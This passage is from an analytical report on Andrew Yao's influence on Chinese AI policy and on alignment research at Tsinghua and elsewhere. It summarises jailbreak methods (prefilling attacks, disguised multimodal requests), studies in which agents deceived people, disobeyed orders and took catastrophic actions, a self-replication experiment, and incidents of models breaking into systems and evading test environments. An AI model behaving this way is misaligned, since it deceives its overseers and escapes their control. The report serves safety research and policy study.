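*Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, went further in November with an essay under the byline Qing Yuan. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", and might even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage on 27 November. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post also cautions that the essay may express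 only the journal's view.

The essay's remedies are much milder than its warning. Qing Yuan quoted Xi on keeping AI under human control, but proposed that countries begin by cooperating on less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Neither the essay nor Xi's speech includes the most demanding measures Yao has endorsed, such as spending a third of AI research budgets on safety or delaying the release of a dangerous model. If Yao's standing has influenced the leadership, it has changed how they describe the danger more than it has won their support for his remedies.

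The most concrete step is a set of guidelines for AI agents that the internet regulator and other bodies issued in May 2026. According to The Straits Times, developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users should have the final say over an agent's decisions. Reuters did not link the guidelines to any scientist.

### Who briefs the Politburo?

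The Politburo, the group of about two dozen people at the top of the Party, sometimes invites an expert to lecture at a "collective study session". In the 2024 interview, Sheehan said he had not seen Yao's name linked to one, though he would not be surprised if Yao presented at that level. Gao Wen, who runs a large AI laboratory and is a dean at Peking University, lectured at the first session on AI, in 2018.

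The second session on AI took place in April 2025, after that interview, and Yao did not lecture there either. The speaker was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, an engineer known for his research on computer vision and on combining human and machine judgement. At the session, Xi asked for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He repeated almost the same list at WAIC in 2026, which suggests that Party drafters were building on their own earlier texts.

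Sheehan called Yao one of the computer scientists the government listens to most, but said outsiders could only infer from circumstantial evidence whether his message on safety reached the top. That overall judgement still seems right. The public list of lecturers covers only a small part of the advice leaders receive. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, to which Yao belongs, also sends the government advisory reports, many of which stay private. Yao's absence from the two sessions is therefore only weak evidence against his influence, although his presence would have been the best evidence for it.

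### Other explanations

Chinese officials have repeatedly said they fear exclusion from international rule-making on AI. Sheehan notes that this gave China a reason to attend the 2023 Bletchley summit and sign its declaration, which imposed no new requirements, whether or not Chinese leaders shared the declaration's concerns. The same fear could explain the creation of CnAISDA and texts for foreign audiences, including the Global AI Governance Initiative. It explains the plenum decision and the rules for agents less well, because those address China's own bureaucracy and companies. It would also give officials a reason to promote Yao, so his prominence could be partly a result of policy.

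Incidents in 2026 would explain why Qing Yuan wrote of "signs" that models are escaping constraint. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, and The Straits Times reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a British government testing environment in August. The essay also cites AI-assisted attacks on city water and power systems that year. But these incidents cannot explain why the regulator described self-replicating AI in 2024.

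Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six major AI risks in September 2026, starting with threats to China's political system and ideology. Chen also warned about the hacking abilities of two American models. These worries about political control and cybersecurity would lead the government to want controllable AI even without Yao's influence. Because *anquan* can mean both "safety" and "security", one policy can serve both Yao's concerns and Chen's.

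Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that Chinese policy moves in cycles between control and growth, depending on how leaders see the country's technological position and economy. That could help explain when leaders become receptive to warnings, whoever gives them.

**Other scientists.** Gao has had at least as clear a route to the leadership as Yao, through his 2018 lecture and his seats on several high-level advisory bodies. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper arguing that an intelligence explosion would end in catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures. The *Qiushi* essay uses the same concept, and in this respect it is closer to Gao's paper than to Yao's point about missing guarantees. But at WAIC in 2024 Gao described artificial general intelligence as a distant possibility, while Yao wanted research to shift urgently towards safety.

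Zhou Bowen, the director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, made the same argument as Yao at that conference. His laboratory also publishes technical safety research and policy papers. Zeng sits on the government's expert committee and briefed the UN Security Council on AI in 2023. Logogram treats the ideas of such people as one of the forces that shape Chinese policy. It profiles Zhou and two other senior AI scientists, Huang Tiejun and Zhang Bo.

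Yao's personal standing is most likely to have mattered in the dialogues he founded with Bengio. Without him, China would have had no Turing laureate to help found them, and the meetings might have carried less weight with officials. China would still have had the 2021 norms, Gao's access to the Politburo and Zhou's laboratory.

### The case against slowing down

Many influential people in China put more emphasis on developing AI. Gong Ke, a former president of Nankai University, told Caixin (2026) in October that not developing AI was the greatest danger and that nobody should halt progress by demanding absolute safety. He favoured "agile governance", in which regulators adapt quickly, engineers build ethical rules into their designs and developers monitor models for as long as they are in use. At the Sanders event, Xue had used the same term for China's approach.

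Gong's argument is backed by an old Party slogan, that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Sheehan noted in 2024 that scholars and advisers often invoked it. The argument also has merit, because a country that falls behind may have to rely on a rival's systems to defend its networks, or go without. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents because more restricted American models had proved less useful.

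*Hongqi Wengao*, another Party theory magazine, published a harsher criticism five months before the *Qiushi* essay. Yang Jianlei, one of three contributors to *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), argued that AI is a tool without consciousness or independent judgement. He warned that panic about machines replacing people, like blind faith in algorithms, could lead to strategic mistakes. But a system can pursue a badly chosen goal or evade a control without being conscious, so his point does not rebut much of Yao's concern. The two articles show that the Party's theorists have not settled on one view.

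Chinese officials have been hostile to foreign proposals for a slowdown. In an essay in September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, called for both slower AI development and tighter controls on chip exports to China. China's foreign ministry called the essay fearmongering. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quoted Chinese experts who saw both sides of the American debate as attempts to contain China. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that these attacks were mostly about how Amodei had portrayed China. They found that Chinese technologists and policy specialists were sceptical of his motives and doubted that a slowdown would work, but did not reject the idea outright. Some influential policy specialists told them they were increasingly worried about risks from frontier AI and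 interested in pacing development as one response.

Gong and Yao agree on more than the slogan suggests. Yao expects AI to bring a golden age for science, and Gong wants safeguards. They differ mainly over what should happen before a powerful model is released. Yao has signed statements in favor of requiring developers to show first that it is safe enough, while Gong relies more on watching the model and correcting problems as they appear. Gong's approach is reasonable for failures that people can notice and repair, but a loss of control would leave them unable to do so.

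## How much alignment research comes from Yao's institute and his students?

A handful of people at IIIS and the College of AI do alignment research, which is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is a small part of what the two institutions do. Most of this research is on why models that refuse harmful requests can be tricked into answering them. Much less of it is on systems that deceive people or escape their control, the dangers described in the statements Yao has signed.

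The total depends on what counts as alignment research. A broad count includes training on human preferences, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind those people prefer. This makes models more useful as well as safer, so companies would do it even if nobody worried about AI risk. A stricter count leaves out preference training but includes robustness, which is whether a model's safeguards still work under attack and after later changes. The strictest count includes only deception, oversight of systems more capable than their overseers, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and loss of control.

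| Researcher | Post | Yao Class graduate | Main work related to alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi Wu | IIIS, at the time of his 2024 paper | Yes | Preference training |
| Kaifeng Lyu | IIIS, assistant professor | Yes | Robustness of safety training, some theory of oversight |
| Tianxing He | IIIS, assistant professor | No | Attacks on language models and agents |
| Xu Wei | IIIS, deputy director | No | Catastrophic choices and deception by agents |
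| Yinpeng Dong | College of AI, assistant professor | No | Attacks, benchmarks and safety training |

### Training on human preferences

Wu earned his doctorate at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, who later founded IDAIS with Yao. In 2024, Wu's group at IIIS published *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, which compares two ways of training language models on preferences.

In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), developers first train a separate "reward model" to predict which answers people will like. The language model then writes answers, receives scores and shifts towards whatever scores well, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. For each pair of answers, A preferred and B rejected, it adjusts the language model to reduce

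loss = −log σ( β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)] )

Here π is the probability that the new model gives an answer, π₀ is the same probability for the starting model, β is a constant and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the new model's probability of giving A rises relative to B.

The formula's weakness is that it covers only answers in the data. If the starting model writes A half the time, B half the time and never C, a new model that writes A one time in ten, C nine times in ten and never B would have a perfect loss of zero, although nobody said C was good. PPO guards against this by scoring the model's own answers during training and penalizing answers the starting model would never have given.

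Wu's group found that well-tuned PPO beat DPO on both dialogue and programming. On a set of competition problems, its model solved 22.4 per cent, against 16.4 per cent for AlphaCode, a somewhat larger system from DeepMind. Later that year Ivison and colleagues, in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, also found PPO ahead, but by at most 2.5 per cent in mathematics. They found that better preference data made more difference than the choice of method. Wu's study is useful to anyone who trains language models, but its most impressive result is better code, so it counts as alignment research only in the broad sense.

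### Why safety training is shallow

Among researchers at IIIS, Kaifeng Lyu has received the most recognition for work on safety. His Tsinghua University staff page lists "AI Safety/Alignment" among his fields. He graduated from Tsinghua in 2019 and completed a doctorate at Princeton in 2024.

That year he co-wrote *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, with Xiangyu Qi as lead author. It examines why such simple attacks work on models that refuse harmful requests. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. The researchers compared models before and after safety training and found that the training had mostly changed the first few tokens of their responses. The models had learned to open with words such as "I cannot", and after that opening even a model without safety training tends to keep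 refusing.

They then did the reverse, writing the first few tokens of a harmful answer and letting the safety-trained model continue. As they supplied more tokens, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over half.

The researchers proposed two remedies. The first trains the model on answers that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal, so that it learns to recover. The second limits how much later training can change the first few tokens. Both made the models harder to break, though some attacks still worked.

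A companion paper, *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, deals with customers who adapt a safe model to their own task. Training a chatbot on harmless maths problems can weaken its refusals. Developers normally wrap each user's message in a fixed template, which may include an instruction to refuse harmful requests. Lyu and his co-authors found that leaving this instruction out during the extra training and adding it back afterwards was safer than the common-sense choice of using the same template throughout. This kept much of the improvement on the task while reducing harmful answers.

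Other researchers are still working on both problems. *AsFT* (2025) and *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) cite the paper on shallow alignment and propose ways to protect safety during later training. The second constrains "safety tokens", which is close to one of the original remedies. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) cites both of Lyu's papers and extends the question about templates to distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. These citations show that the questions are still open, but not that the 2024 remedies would protect today's much stronger models.

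IIIS deserves only part of the credit for these two papers. When the paper on shallow alignment came out in June 2024, Lyu and most of his co-authors were at Princeton, and the others were at Google. The paper won an award in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and by that autumn Lyu was teaching at IIIS. The companion paper is more closely linked to IIIS because one of its three lead authors, Xinran Gu, was a doctoral student there.

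On his personal home page, Kaifeng Lyu asks whether researchers can find "a systematic method like cryptography" that would solve a large class of AI safety problems for good. This question is very close to Yao's complaint that AI lacks theoretical guarantees. Lyu studied in Yao's programme and later organised its seminar, so he may have picked up the idea there. But he has also written a paper with Shafi Goldwasser, another cryptographer with a Turing Award, and anyone trained in theory could arrive at the same question.

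Alignment has not been his main subject so far. Around the start of 2026, his home page listed 32 conference papers and named four works under safety and alignment. The newest papers were about training data and learning rates.

### Attacks and defences

Dong, who is also assistant to the dean of the College of AI, has worked on a different remedy for shallow safety training. In 2025, he and his colleagues developed STAIR, a method that trains a model to reason about the risks of a request before answering.

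1. The researchers teach the model to write out its reasoning in separate steps.
2. The model explores many branching lines of reasoning, and a search procedure scores them for both safety and helpfulness.
3. The model trains on comparisons between better and worse steps, and then repeats the process with its improved self.
4. A separate scoring model can pick out the best reasoning when someone uses the system.

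With that last step, STAIR resisted common attacks about as well as Claude 3.5, a leading commercial model of 2024. The College of AI promoted the paper as a move from "Shallow Alignment" to "Deliberate Consideration". Tsinghua University's Yinpeng Dong says the method has also been used to align DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Anyone can retrain that model, so DeepSeek itself may not have adopted the method. STAIR depends on the model's written reasoning guiding its answers, which may not happen in a deceptive model.

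Like Lyu, Dong worked on his subject before he arrived. He trained in Tsinghua's computer science department under Jun Zhu and worked there until February 2025. His best-known paper, from 2018, describes a way to make small changes to an image that fool a recognition system even when the attacker cannot see inside it. He has since helped build safety benchmarks for models that handle images and video.

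Tianxing He joined IIIS in September 2024 and also works part-time at the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The IDAIS website's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists him as a participant in the dialogues, which links him to Yao's diplomacy as well as Yao's institute. He describes several safety projects from 2025 in *Tianxing He*.

- **Disguised requests.** He and his colleagues hid harmful requests from models that read both text and images. They put a disguised version in an image, explained in the text how to decode it, and presented the task as work on a video game. The idea came from cryptography. Against GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the attack succeeded more than 97 per cent of the time.
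- **Selfish agents.** In a team of AI agents, one malicious member can manipulate the others for its own benefit while the team still does its job. The researchers tested four types, which they called Scapegoater, Boaster, Self-Dealer and Free-Rider.
- **Code-breaking skills.** A benchmark of 135 multiple-choice questions, 150 hacking challenges and 18 proofs measured how much cryptography language models know. They did well at undergraduate level.

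These projects help developers find weaknesses, but none gives a model better aims. The selfish agents, for example, misbehaved because the researchers had designed them to. He divides his time between safety and simulation. His simulation work includes a simulated city with households and a central bank, and a study of chatbots that play anime characters. He has also started a monthly AI safety lunch in Beijing, where two students present each time.

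### Deception and oversight

*Nuclear Deployed* (2025), which Xu Wei co-wrote with Rongwu Xu and others, comes closest to the dangers described in the statements Yao has signed. The researchers ran 14,400 simulations with 12 language models. Each model played an agent with an important task, in a situation where a catastrophic action, such as a nuclear strike, would help it succeed. Some agents took the action and some deceived people, although nobody had told them to do either. Agents also disobeyed direct orders, and better reasoning often made these problems worse.

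The researchers built these scenarios to bring out dangerous behaviour, and a model may treat them as fiction, so the results cannot show how often a real agent would act this way. They do show that a model trained to be helpful, harmless and honest can abandon harmlessness and honesty when they conflict with its task.

Lyu has contributed to the theory of oversight. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 could outperform a much weaker model on a task after learning the task from that model's labels. This matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (2025), Marko Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues examined whether the effect requires a model as sophisticated as GPT-4.

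The paper studies very simple networks of the form f(x) = u₁s(w₁·x) + … + uₙs(wₙ·x), where s is a fixed function, the w's are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the u's. A student network with many units is trained only on labels from a teacher network with few units. The paper proves that the student can still become more accurate than the teacher if training stops early, because the student learns the main pattern in the labels before it learns to copy the teacher's mistakes. It also proves limits on how much more accurate the student can become.

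This is a theorem about oversight, the kind of result researchers in Yao's field value. But it applies only to a student model with no aims of its own, so its guarantee doesn't cover a capable system that misleads its supervisor.

### Yao's own papers and institutions

Yao did not write any of these papers. He co-wrote *Cumulative Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) with Yang Yuan of IIIS and others. It presents a method for improving how models solve problems, in which one copy of a model proposes a step, another checks it and a third decides when the problem is solved. With GPT-4, the method solved 98 per cent of puzzles in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24. The paper is capability research because the checker looks for errors in logic and arithmetic, not bad intentions.

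A full search of Yao's publications might still find an alignment paper, especially since some surveys in the field have dozens of authors. His best-known publication on AI risk, the 2024 *Science* article, is about policy.

The College of AI has begun to organise work on safety. Yao met the Safe AI Forum there in March 2026 for what Tsinghua University called a "joint AI safety seminar", but the university gave no agenda or results. The meeting was probably part of a wider tour, since *Safe AI Forum Visits I-AIIG* (Tsinghua University, 2026) records a visit to Xue Lan's institute on 6 March. The seminar is evidence of contact with foreign safety specialists but not of a research project.

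In July, the college took a more substantial step and launched an AI safety hub, which Tsinghua University announced under the name 清智 (Qingzhi) along with an international research symposium. The host of The Cognitive Revolution, an American podcast, attended the launch. According to the podcast's notes, *Nathan Goes to China*, speakers said they wanted to match Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, two centres where safety researchers work side by side. They planned to send students abroad and host foreign researchers. The presentations drew on work by Apollo Research, METR and Redwood Research, Western groups that study deception, dangerous capabilities and control. If the hub follows their example, it will add to the kind of research IIIS has done least. Yao's role in creating the hub is undocumented.

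Tsinghua University's recruitment notice *WE ARE HIRING* gives the college's mission as advancing the foundations of AI and applying AI in other disciplines. The college as a whole has not declared safety a priority.

Yao also chairs WAICA, WAIC's academic conference, which first took place in 2026. In a short news article, 王 described it as China's first independently run, top-tier international AI conference and did not mention a safety track. That omission is weak evidence that there wasn't one, and only the full programme could settle the question.

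### Where Yao Class graduates go

The best-known graduates founded companies, such as Megvii and Pony.ai, or went into general AI research. The Wire China (2026) calls Tsinghua one of the main drivers of China's AI talent boom. The Star's *A 75-year-old Harvard grad is propelling China’s AI ambitions* says the Yao Class has profoundly influenced China's technology pioneers.

Shunyu Yao, a more recent example, went from the Yao Class to a doctorate at Princeton and a job at OpenAI, and became Tencent's chief AI scientist in December 2025. (A physicist of the same name, also from Tsinghua, worked at Anthropic and then Google DeepMind.) His best-known method, ReAct, lets language models alternate between reasoning and actions such as looking something up. It is capability research, since it helped make today's AI agents possible.

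Lyu is the strongest example of a graduate who works on safety, and Wu is another if preference training counts as safety work. Both did their doctorates in the United States and returned to IIIS. Two undergraduates from Lyu's group have since left for doctorates at Stanford and Princeton. These are individual cases, and famous founders are much easier to find than safety researchers employed by companies. A proper comparison would have to follow whole graduating classes.

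### Other Chinese research groups

Chinese research on AI safety has grown much faster than the small group around Yao. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months and identified 11 key research groups. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Concordia AI's database shows 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026, up from a couple a month in 2023.

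At that rate, Chinese researchers publish 600 to 720 papers a year. To account for a tenth of them, IIIS would have to publish at least 60 a year, far more than the papers by Lyu, He and Xu suggest. The comparison is rough because their home pages don't list every paper and Concordia AI's totals depend on which papers it counts as relevant to frontier safety. Counting papers also gives a minor benchmark the same weight as a prize-winning paper.

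Peking University has a more concentrated programme. Its *LLM Safety Alignment Center* describes the work of a team under Yang Yaodong, including BeaverTails, a dataset for safety training, and an algorithm called Safe RLHF. Ordinary preference training combines helpfulness and harmlessness in one score, so a very helpful answer can score well even if it is somewhat dangerous. Safe RLHF trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. It then trains the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping average harm below a limit, and raises the penalty for harm whenever the average exceeds that limit. Researchers elsewhere use the team's data, and Wu's group used some of it in its comparison of DPO and PPO.

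Zhou Bowen's Shanghai AI Laboratory is much larger than any university group. He is the last author of *R²AI* (2025), on AI that can resist threats and recover from them. Another centre in Beijing works on the safety of AI that surpasses humans. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation leads it, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners, according to Beijing Normal University's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*.

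The Chinese experiment that bears most directly on Yao's red lines came from Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2024), researchers told agents built on two open-weight models to copy themselves. One succeeded in half of its trials and the other in nine out of ten. The Beijing statement that Yao signed had ruled out self-copying without explicit human approval. Because the agents were following instructions, the experiment showed that they could copy themselves, but not that they would do so unprompted.

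Tsinghua groups outside Yao's institutions also do safety research. Zhu's group in the computer science department trained Dong, and other groups there work on the safety of language models. Some papers are hard to assign to one department. *AI Safety in China #26*, for instance, credits a security framework for the AI agent OpenClaw only to "Tsinghua University and Ant Group". Counting all of Tsinghua's safety papers as Yao's would greatly overstate his role.
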